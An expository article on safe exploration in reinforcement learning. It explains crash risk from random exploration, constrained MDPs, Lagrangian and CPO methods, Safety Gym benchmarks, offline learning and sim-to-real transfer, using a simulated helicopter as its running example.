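# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: how to limit dangerous trial and error

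## Why trial and error can harm, and the terms needed to discuss it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Nobody gives it the correct answers, so it has to try actions to find out what they do. A bad try in a board game only wastes time, but with a helicopter, a gas turbine or a car it can destroy the machine or injure someone. Safe exploration is the study of how to let an agent learn in such settings while limiting the damage its trials cause.

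### States, actions and rewards

At each step of learning, the agent observes the state, meaning the facts about its situation that affect what happens next, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run of the task from start to end.

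Researchers usually model this arrangement as a Markov decision process. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $T$ determines which state follows a given action in a given state, often only as a set of probabilities. The reward function $R$ assigns the numerical reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

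The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of its rewards over time:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. This matters for safety because it also shrinks the penalty for a future disaster. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with steps of a tenth of a second, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. An agent with that discount factor would give a crash five seconds away about 8% of the weight of a crash now.

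### The hovering task

A simulated helicopter that several research groups have used makes these terms concrete. The agent must keep the helicopter as close as it can to a fixed point in wind. The simulator's physics come from recorded flights of a real model helicopter. In the version used in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014), 12 numbers describe the state: position, velocity, rate of rotation and orientation, each along three axes. An action sets four controls, which govern the main rotor's forward and sideways tilt, its lift, and the tail rotor. The agent makes ten decisions a second for ten minutes, so a full flight has 6,000 control steps.

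A flight ends early in a crash if any of the following happens:

- speed along any axis passes 5 m/s;
- position is off by more than 20 m;
- the helicopter spins faster than two full turns a second about any axis;
- its orientation is more than 30 degrees from the target.

The reward at each step is minus the sum of the squared deviations from the target, so a perfect step scores zero and any other step scores below zero. A crash brings the same penalty as the worst possible flying for the rest of the ten minutes, so an early crash is penalized more than a late one. The task's designers set the discount factor to 1, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

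### Why the agent must explore

The agent starts without knowing $T$ or $R$. It can only build up estimates, commonly of $Q(s,a)$, the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it would never find out that some neglected action was better. Exploration means trying actions with unknown results in order to learn from them.

The most common rule for doing so is epsilon-greedy. With probability $\epsilon$ the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. Every available action therefore has a chance of at least $\epsilon$ divided by the number of actions, however bad its estimate. In Murphy's example with two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent picks the worse action 5% of the time whether the estimated rewards are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9.

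Helicopter controls are continuous, like a joystick. The usual way to explore with such controls is to add random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to the action the policy chooses, as *MaxInfoRL* (2024) describes. The width of the bell, $\sigma$, determines how far the actions stray from the policy's choices, so García and Fernández call it a risk parameter. A fixed $\sigma$ gives the same noise distribution in every state, whether the helicopter is drifting at 4.9 m/s or nearly still.

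More sophisticated exploration rules are not necessarily safer. Boltzmann exploration picks actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated reward, so it almost never chooses an action with an estimate of 1 over one with an estimate of 9. But the estimates come from experience, so the agent has no low estimate for a dive it has never tried. Other algorithms steer the agent towards unfamiliar states by adding a reward bonus for those it has rarely visited. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues write in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that random, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration "are not safe", because the random component always leaves some chance of a fatal step.

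A small calculation shows how quickly that chance adds up. Suppose a helicopter has a policy that never crashes when left alone. Now make 1% of its actions random, and suppose that one random action in 1,000 causes a crash. (Both figures are invented for the illustration.) The chance of a crash at any one step is $0.01 \times 0.001$, or one in 100,000. The chance of getting through a whole flight is

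$$(1 - 0.00001)^{6000} \approx 0.942,$$

so about 5.8% of flights crash, or some 58 in 1,000. After 12 flights the chance of at least one crash has passed one half, and after 50 it is about 95%. Reducing the random share to 0.1% brings the crash rate down to about 0.6% of flights, but the agent then makes only six trials per flight where it used to make 60. The price is still one crash per 1,000 trials.

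The real risk is less uniform than this. A wrong input is far more dangerous near the edge of the permitted region than in a steady hover, and several wrong inputs in a row are worse than the same number spread out. García and Fernández warn that epsilon-greedy may cause constant helicopter crashes when the share of random actions is high.

### Error states, irreversible actions and fallback policies

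An error state is one that counts as damage or injury and ends the episode. García and Fernández, following earlier work, write the set of error states as $\Phi$ and keep it separate from the states in which an episode ends normally. Their definition includes harm to "any external entities" as well as to the agent. The individual exploration risk is the chance that one agent reaches an error state through its own trials while it learns. In the illustration, it was 5.8% for an agent that learned from a single flight and about 95% for one that needed 50. Researchers have several more formal measures of risk, most based on the probability of ending in $\Phi$.

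An action is irreversible if nothing the agent can do afterwards will restore the earlier situation. This is different from causing an error. For example, a skier who goes down into a valley with no lift is unhurt but cannot get back. Reversibility also comes in degrees. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a paper about AI agents that operate software, distinguishes exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. It warns that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Someone must also have saved the earlier state, have the authority to restore it, and have checked that the recovery works.

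The irreversible step often comes well before the visible damage. Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition will never occur. Their test problem is a simplified gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high power the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. A step counts as fatal if its reward falls below −1. Under their equations, a state with a fuel level of 0.95 and a humming level of 3 has a reward of about 3.3, close to the best available. Even if the agent then cuts the fuel as fast as the rules allow, the next three rewards are about 2.2, −0.4 and −5.9, and no other choice of actions avoids a fatal step by the third. An agent that judged danger by its current reward would therefore detect the problem too late to prevent it.

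Many methods rely on a fallback policy, a safe but mediocre policy that takes over when the learner is in danger or in unfamiliar territory. Hans and colleagues call it a backup policy and use it to return the system to an area already known to be safe. They point out that an existing industrial plant often has a basic controller that can serve this purpose. A fallback policy can perform far worse than a learned one, which is why learning is still worthwhile. In García and Fernández's hovering experiments, the fallback controller averaged about −78,000 per flight, while a near-optimal policy averaged about −14,000. A fallback policy also has to take over before the system reaches a supercritical state, because from there it cannot guarantee safety.

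### The assumption that every mistake can be undone

Much of the theory of exploration avoids this difficulty by assuming ergodicity. A Markov decision process is ergodic if, for any two states, some policy gets the agent from one to the other with probability 1. This means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) put it in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. An algorithm can then keep heading for the states it has visited least, because a mistake can only delay it. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

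The assumption that every state can be reached from every other fails for a helicopter, because no sequence of the four control inputs can bring a wreck back to a steady hover. This is easy to miss in a simulator, where each episode starts with an intact helicopter. On an airfield, a person has to supply a replacement. Moldovan and Abbeel contrast the usual algorithms with a novice flying a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and for a long time stays low enough that it would still land safely if the power were cut.

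The assumption also takes less obvious forms. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, find that nearly all of learning theory makes it, explicitly or implicitly. Some proofs reset the agent periodically. Others compare the agent's performance only with the best still possible from the state it has reached. An agent that has ruined everything then counts as a success, because no later action could do any better.

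Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show what happens without such help. The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing tells the agent which is which. Either action could be the only route to high reward or a permanent trap, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that in general environments, unlimited exploration ends in the agent's destruction or incapacity. The solution is to give the agent information that it doesn't have to gain through its own trials.

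### Harm while learning and harm afterwards

A finished policy may be safe even if the agent wrecked many machines while learning it. García and Fernández ran several learners on the hovering task for 5,000 episodes each and counted crashes separately from reward. An evolutionary method that had won a 2009 competition on the same task earned slightly more reward than their own algorithm but crashed significantly more often. All of its crashes came early in learning, so a test of only the final policy would have missed them.

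Conversely, an agent may train without causing harm, for instance in a simulator, and then do damage on the real system. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which deals with industrial process control, criticises well-known safe learning methods because they address safety during training but take deployment for granted. It treats deployment as a separate decision with unequal consequences, because wrongly approving a policy can cause safety violations, while declining to approve it only forgoes any performance gain over the fallback.

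Training and deployment are harder to separate when an agent keeps learning in use. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that under uncertain dynamics every interaction is to some extent exploratory, even when exploration is not the purpose. Crashes during learning still need to be counted separately from crashes by the finished policy, because a method can have few of one and many of the other.

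### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

The 2015 survey by García and Fernández covers both kinds of harm and divides methods by whether they change the agent's objective or how it explores. Methods that change the objective might maximise the worst-case return instead of the average, subtract a penalty for risk, or maximise return subject to a limit on harm. Methods that change only exploration either steer it with a measure of risk or give the agent outside knowledge. The two categories overlap, as the survey notes, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

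Changing the objective has a weakness early on, when the agent still has to discover which states are bad. In the hovering experiments, a learner that penalised risk needed about 3,000 episodes to learn where the risk lay, and its crashes fell considerably only after that.

Outside knowledge can help from the first flight, and the survey sorts it into three kinds. Initial knowledge gives the learner a better starting point, such as a first set of policies or value estimates taken from an existing controller. Demonstrations are recordings of another agent or a person doing the task, from which the learner derives a policy or a model of the system before it acts on its own. Neither kind gives the agent guidance when it explores states they don't cover. Teacher advice is meant for those states, since the teacher stays available while the agent learns. Either the agent asks for help or the teacher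 decides to step in. The teacher can be a person or a simple controller, and García and Fernández note that it does not have to be an expert in the task.

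## Deciding what must not happen and how much risk to accept

Whatever outside knowledge the agent gets, someone must first decide which outcomes count as harm and how much risk of them to accept. The simplest way to express that decision is to include a large penalty for harmful outcomes in the reward, as the hovering task does for crashes, but a penalty has two weaknesses.

### Why a penalty for crashing is not enough

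A crash penalty determines how much extra reward offsets a crash. An agent that maximises expected return will accept an extra crash probability $p$ whenever the reward it gains is more than $p$ times the penalty. If the penalty is 10,000 points, the agent will accept an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of crashing for any gain above 10 points. A designer who wants at most one crash in a million flights can't work out the right penalty in advance, because it depends on how much reward the risky behaviour brings, which nobody knows before learning starts. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) make this argument for specifying safety separately from reward in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

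The usable range of penalties can be narrow. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a smaller safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued the reward and committed massive safety violations. With a coefficient of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

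The other weakness is that the agent learns about the penalty only by receiving it. A penalty of a million points has no effect on the agent's estimates until the first crash, and one crash is rarely enough. Temporal-difference learning, a common way to estimate $Q$, moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. In its simplest form, the first crash lowers only the estimate for the last action before it, and the agent needs more crashes before the penalty affects the earlier decisions that caused them. García and Fernández point out that learned estimates of risk have the same problem.

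### Ways to state the limit

A safety constraint removes the exchange rate by limiting harm directly. The most natural quantity to limit is the probability of reaching an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write it in the same form as a return:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \bar r_t\right]$$

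Here $\bar r_t$ is 1 when the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise. Because an error state ends the episode, the sum with $\gamma = 1$ is exactly the probability of an error when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. A smaller $\gamma$ gives less weight to later errors. The agent then looks for the highest return among policies whose risk is below a threshold the user chooses. Geibel and Wysotzki used the method to control the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column.

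A constrained Markov decision process generalises this. It adds a cost $c_t$ to each step, separate from the reward, and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

$J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ the expected cost. Limiting expected cost suits harms that add up, such as wear or battery use, better than it suits disasters, because an average does not show how the harm is distributed. Without discounting, a limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the others.

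A chance constraint, which limits the probability of violation, distinguishes those two cases. It requires $P(\sum_t c_t \ge C) \le \varepsilon$, which caps the share of episodes in which total cost reaches $C$ but does not measure how bad those episodes are. The conditional value at risk measures severity by averaging the cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes.

Two other rules use the return itself. A minimum acceptable return requires $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \ge \alpha$, where $R$ is the return and $\alpha$ is a floor. The worst-case, or minimax, rule picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is best:

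$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi} R(w)$$

The set $\Omega_\pi$ contains every run that could occur under policy $\pi$. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) gave algorithms for this rule.

### One choice under different rules

Heger's example, which García and Fernández reproduce in their survey, shows how much the rule matters. Policy A has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44 + 2\gamma$. Policy B has $310 + 2\gamma$ for both. A's expected return is one point higher than B's, but its worst case is 266 points lower.

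The rules that use probabilities need one more number. Suppose that A's bad outcome happens 1% of the time and that A otherwise earns a fixed amount, which must then be about $313.7 + 2\gamma$. (The 1% is invented for the illustration.)

| Rule | Policy chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest expected return | A |
| Highest worst-case return | B |
| Expected return of at least 300, then the highest | A |
| At most a 5% chance of a return below 300 | A |
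| At most a 0.5% chance of a return below 300 | B |
| Best average over the worst 5% of runs | B (310 against about 260, plus $2\gamma$ each) |
| At most a 0.5% chance of an error state, if the bad outcome is a crash | B |
| Expected cost of at most 2, if the bad outcome costs 100 | A |

A minimum on the average return can't rule out A without also ruling out the other option, because A's average is higher. The 5% chance constraint and the average over the worst 5% of runs give different results because only the worst-5% average depends on how low the bad return is.

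### When worst-case learning becomes too pessimistic

The worst-case rule ignores probability. In gusty wind, almost any policy for flying a helicopter could lead to a crash, so under this rule a policy that crashes once in a million flights ranks no better than one that crashes every other flight at the same point. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the criterion typically too restrictive.

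Heger's learning algorithm makes the effect permanent. After each step it updates its estimate as follows:

$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow \min\left(\hat Q(s_t,a_t),\; r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} \hat Q(s_{t+1},a)\right)$$

The estimate can go down but never up, so one freak result permanently marks an action as bad. Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm in 2003 on a simulated cliff edge where actions had partly random results. García and Fernández report that he found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. As a compromise, he proposed replacing the value of the best next action with a weighted average of the best and worst next actions' values, $(1-\beta)\max_a Q + \beta \min_a Q$. At $\beta = 0.5$ the agent was about as pessimistic as Heger's, though it sometimes reached the goal.

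A narrower worst-case approach is to maximise the expected return under the worst of a set of plausible models of the system. This protects against a mistaken estimate of how the helicopter responds, without assuming that every possible gust will occur.

### Matching the limit to the situation

In a 2011 version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel describe three kinds of safety requirement, each suited to a different situation. A robot crawling through earthquake rubble must always be able to get back, so it needs a constraint on reversibility. A chemical plant testing different settings to cut costs must keep earning enough to cover its expenses, so it needs a floor on expected return. A helicopter can be required to stay within a list of safe states, because experienced pilots can specify the ranges of position, speed and orientation from which it would land safely if the controls were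 shut off.

All three have the same mathematical form. The agent maximises an exploration objective, such as a bonus for seeing new places, while keeping the expected value of a separate safety objective above a bound. If no policy meets the bound, the agent maximises safety instead. Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use an approximation that takes about as much computation as ordinary planning. They tested the reversibility version on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. It moved only where the heights it had already seen guaranteed a way back, and it uncovered the whole area it could safely reach. A standard explorer with the same bonus jumped into pits and got stuck.

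Each requirement has a weakness. Ray and colleagues object that requiring reversibility rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Reversibility also allows harm that the agent can cause and still get back to its earlier state, such as bumping into a person. A minimum return protects only what the reward measures, so an agent could keep a plant profitable while damaging its equipment. A list of safe states has to exclude supercritical states as well as error states.

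Because risk adds up from flight to flight, the limit also has to cover all of learning. Keeping the chance of a crash at 5% over 5,000 learning flights requires a limit of about one crash per 100,000 flights. Showing that a fixed policy is that safe takes about 300,000 crash-free flights.

### Lagrangian methods

Once someone has set the limit, the agent needs a way to learn within it. Lagrangian methods go back to a penalty but adjust its size automatically. They solve

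$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the current price of a unit of cost. Learning repeats three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a number of episodes and estimates the average return and the average cost.
2. It changes the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
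3. It updates the price to $\lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)$, or to zero if the result is negative. The number $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose the limit is 25, the average cost is 85, $\eta$ is 0.01 and $\lambda$ starts at zero. The agent's first update does not account for safety. $\lambda$ then rises to 0.6 and keeps rising for as long as the cost stays above the limit. Once the cost has fallen, $\lambda$ may be higher than necessary, which makes the agent overcautious until $\lambda$ comes down again.

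The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the method doesn't guarantee that policies stay within it during training. Achiam and colleagues' four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and exceeded the limit faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a high multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against confusing Lagrangian methods with a hard safety filter, and adds that physical systems often need further safeguards during training and use.

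### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep the intermediate policies near the limit as well. It calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update and changes the policy only a little at a time. An update goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy and uses the results to estimate $J_c$ and two gradients. The gradient $g$ shows how small changes to the parameters affect reward, and $b$ shows how they affect cost.
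2. It looks for the change $\Delta$ that raises reward most while the predicted cost stays within the limit:
$$\max_\Delta\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c + b^\top \Delta \le d, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta$$
The second condition defines a trust region. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's choice of actions, and $\delta$ caps the alteration, because the predictions hold only for small changes.
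3. If no change within the trust region meets the cost limit, the agent ignores reward and makes the change that reduces cost fastest.
4. Before accepting a change, it checks the proposed policy against its recorded data, and shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the conditions.

The guarantee that comes with this procedure allows some overshoot. If the trust-region problem has a solution and the agent solves it exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

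$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. If no step can cost more than 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound says nothing once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.07. The guarantee also concerns an average. Methods that certify each action before the agent takes it offer a different and stricter kind of protection.

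In the 2017 experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit on every task, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often exceeded the limit or overcorrected. Achiam and colleagues usually left a margin for error by adding to the cost a learned prediction of whether the agent was about to enter an unsafe state.

### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to let researchers compare such methods on common tasks. Simulated robots move to a target, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards whose layout changes every episode. Ray and colleagues tested three constrained learners on 18 of these environments, along with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, that ignored safety. Each unsafe step added 1 to the cost, and the limit was an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The table gives averages relative to PPO. "Excess cost" is how far the cost exceeded the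 limit at the end of training, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step throughout training.

| Learner | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring safety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, ignoring safety | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO failed to fully meet the limit in nearly all environments, while the Lagrangian methods more or less kept to it by the end of training. CPO's failure contradicted the 2017 result, although Ray and colleagues used harder tasks and left out CPO's learned prediction of danger. Staying safe reduced the Lagrangian methods' performance. With a four-legged robot, their average returns were 0% and 5% of PPO's.

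The experiment measured the overall rate of unsafe steps, not how many times a learner exceeded its limit. Even a learner that kept to the limit by averaging exactly 25 unsafe steps per episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps in a training run of 10 million steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard learners that build no model of their environment and store no past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

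### What newer benchmarks show

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a limit of 25 makes no sense if a single violation is a catastrophe. They set the limit to zero and compared 11 methods on Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. Both older approaches have trouble with a limit of zero. In the Lagrangian method, the penalty weight can only rise, because cost never falls below the limit. CPO can get stuck. For example, the reward may lie beyond a room in which one action is unsafe. Until the agent learns to avoid that action, the quickest way to cut cost is to stop entering the room, and then it never gets the reward. The paper's own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, so the agent can still learn a safe way through the room.

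On a speed-limit task with a hopping robot, SB-TRPO and CPO both completed every episode without a violation. On the much harder task of reaching targets among dense hazards, SB-TRPO completed 68% of episodes without a violation. The safest method, a variant of CPO, completed 88%, but its average return was negative. These figures describe policies at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting, and they recommend additional safeguards when the policy is in use.

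In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with a much faster simulator, again with a limit of 25. Across eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, PPO with a Lagrangian ended within the limit 96% of the time but seldom earned the highest reward. A fixed penalty kept the agent within the limit in 88% of tasks at the easiest level and only 25% at the hardest. The results are also a reason to treat the 2019 rankings with care, because Ray and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and three runs in CRAX left an average uncertainty of about 40% either way on the final score.

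Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations during training, for four methods at the easiest level. On a task where a humanoid robot had to keep to a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. The worst, P3O, was over the limit by an average of more than 25 across all of training. FOCOPS, the only method that never exceeded the limit on this task, barely learned it. A version of the Lagrangian method that damps swings in the multiplier had smaller violations than the plain version on every task where either exceeded the limit. All four methods noticeably exceeded the limit on two navigation tasks. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it.

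## Moving the trials into simulators, recorded data and sandboxes

An agent may need to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it, but it can do so away from the real system. It can practise in a simulator, study recordings of earlier operation, or plan inside a model learned from such recordings. All three are substitutes for the real system, and their errors can end up in the policy.

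### Simulators and randomised physics

Training in a simulator usually goes as follows:

1. Engineers write a model of the system's physics and fit its constants, such as mass and friction, to measurements, as with the recorded flights behind the hovering task.
2. The agent trains in the model for as many episodes as it needs. A crash costs only the time it takes to reset.
3. Engineers run the finished policy on the real system, either unchanged or with some further training there.

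The third step exposes the simulator gap, the difference between the simulator and the real system that can make a policy safe in one and unsafe in the other. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, lists motors, contact between objects and delays among the things that simulators model inaccurately. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) cites an older grasping system that succeeded in 92% of simulated attempts and 80% of real ones, so it failed two and a half times as often on the real robot.

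Engineers try to reduce the gap by randomising the simulator, a technique known as domain randomisation. Before each episode, the simulator draws a set of physical constants $\xi$, such as mass, friction and control delay, from a range of plausible values $p$. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest average return over all of them:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J_r(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

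The resulting policy depends less on any one constant being right, but a good average return can still leave a serious risk. Suppose a policy flies well with 98% of the simulated helicopters and crashes with the other 2%. Its average return may be high, but the real helicopter has only one mass and one control delay. If it resembles the 2%, it will crash repeatedly.

Randomisation also can't make up for a model with the wrong structure. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes work from 2018 in which randomised physics alone was not enough for a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomised only what was still uncertain. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which applies randomisation to a pole on a moving cart, notes that known bounds on the remaining gap between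 simulation and reality assume a finite set of actions. Robot controls are usually continuous, so these bounds usually don't cover them.

*AffordSim* (2026) tested policies on a real robot that had to pick up a banana and place it on a plate. The policies learned from simulated demonstrations, and the simulator varied the scene instead of the physics. The best policy succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts when training had varied the background, the lighting and the objects' positions, but in only 1 of 10 without the variation in position. With so few attempts, 5 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found that varying the scene helped, with the largest gains coming from varying the camera position and the height of the table. Failing half the time is a nuisance when moving a banana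 but would be unacceptable when flying a helicopter.

Engineers can use real failures to decide what to simulate. *Fail2Progress* (2025) generated simulated training data targeting a robot's past failures, and reached an average success rate of 86%, compared with 48% for plain randomisation. This approach suits robots whose failures are minor, such as dropping things, but is less useful where the first real failure destroys the machine.

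### Learning from recorded data

An industrial plant with a basic controller can record its states, actions and rewards without extra risk. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of such records, with no new trials. Unlike behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, it tries to improve on them, for instance by combining the good start of one run with the good finish of another.

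The difficulty comes from temporal-difference learning. For a recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, its usual target for $Q(s,a)$ is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The maximum covers every action available in $s'$, including actions that nobody took there. The learner must estimate the values of those actions from other records, and the maximum favours overestimates.

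Suppose ten actions are all worth 0. The records contain only one of them, which the learner values correctly. Its estimates for the other nine have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, so the highest of the ten estimates will average about 15. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, get less than it expected and lower its estimate. An offline learner can't try the action, so the error remains, and later updates spread the inflated value to earlier states.

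Records of careful operation can lack evidence about which actions are dangerous. If a pilot never tilts a helicopter sharply at 4.5 m/s, the data contain no evidence that doing so is dangerous.

The usual remedy is pessimism about actions with little support in the data. One version subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

$$Q_{\text{low}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - k\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ might be the disagreement among several neural networks trained on the same records, and $k$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a recorded action has an estimated value of 50 and a disagreement of 2, and an unrecorded action has 60 and 15, then with $k = 1$ their values become 48 and 45, so the agent chooses the recorded action.

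Conservative Q-learning, a method from 2020, builds the pessimism into training and needs no separate measure of uncertainty. In a common form, it minimises

$$k\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of records. The logarithm is close to the highest estimate in the state, so minimising it lowers whichever actions look best. The term $-Q(s,a)$ raises the recorded actions again. The last part is the ordinary fit to the target $y$. An overrated action that is missing from the records therefore goes down, and nothing directly pushes it back up.

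This pessimism differs from Heger's worst-case rule, which permanently marks an action as bad after one freak result. It comes from missing evidence, so more data can remove it. Its strength, $k$, is hard to choose. If $k$ is too small, the overrated actions return, and if it is too large, the agent does little more than imitate the records. The most direct way to choose $k$ is to try the resulting policies on the real system, which offline learning was supposed to avoid.

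### Planning inside a learned model

The same records can train a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can then use the model as a simulator, and researchers have evolved helicopter controllers inside such models. It can also use the model to plan while it operates the real system:

1. The agent proposes many sequences of actions, covering perhaps the next two seconds.
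2. It runs each sequence through the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and discards any sequence that leads to a predicted error state.
3. It carries out only the first action of the best remaining sequence, observes the real result, and plans again.

The agent can thus reject a dive it has never flown because the model predicts a crash. This works only if the prediction is right, and errors grow because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. Suppose an error of 1 cm in the helicopter's position grows by 10% at each step. At ten steps a second, it reaches about 1.2 m after five seconds and 20 m after eight, which is the most the helicopter can drift before the flight ends.

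Planning makes the problem worse, because the agent searches for the sequence with the highest predicted return. If the model wrongly predicts that the helicopter can recover from a steep dive, the search may choose the dive because of that error. The same bias makes an offline learner overrate unrecorded actions. Pessimism helps here too. The agent can train several models and penalise plans for which their predictions differ. But models trained on the same records can all make the same wrong prediction about a situation the records don't cover. Replanning at each step limits the growth of errors, but it can't save a helicopter already in a supercritical state.

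### Learning to explore safely before the task is known

Sometimes designers know the dangers before they know the task. A warehouse robot must avoid the same shelves and people wherever its next delivery is. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, use a controlled setting to train a policy, called the guide, whose only job is to move around safely. The guide then protects a second policy, the student, while it learns the real task:

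1. In the controlled setting, the guide receives costs for unsafe steps but no task reward. It earns an artificial reward for the distance it moves at each step and a bonus for varied actions, while a Lagrangian method holds its expected cost under a limit. Violations at this stage do no harm.
2. On the real task, the student starts each episode. After the first unsafe step, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
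3. The student learns from the experience that both policies collect. Besides the task reward, it receives $\omega \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s)$, which is higher for actions that the guide would be likely to choose. The weight $\omega$ equals the current Lagrangian multiplier, so the guide's influence grows while the student is unsafe and fades as it improves.

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the controlled setting stays safe on the real task under three conditions. Both settings must have the same available actions, the real task's cost limit must be no stricter, and the part of the state that the guide observes must be enough to give the same expected future costs in both settings. The last condition amounts to assuming no simulator gap where safety is concerned.

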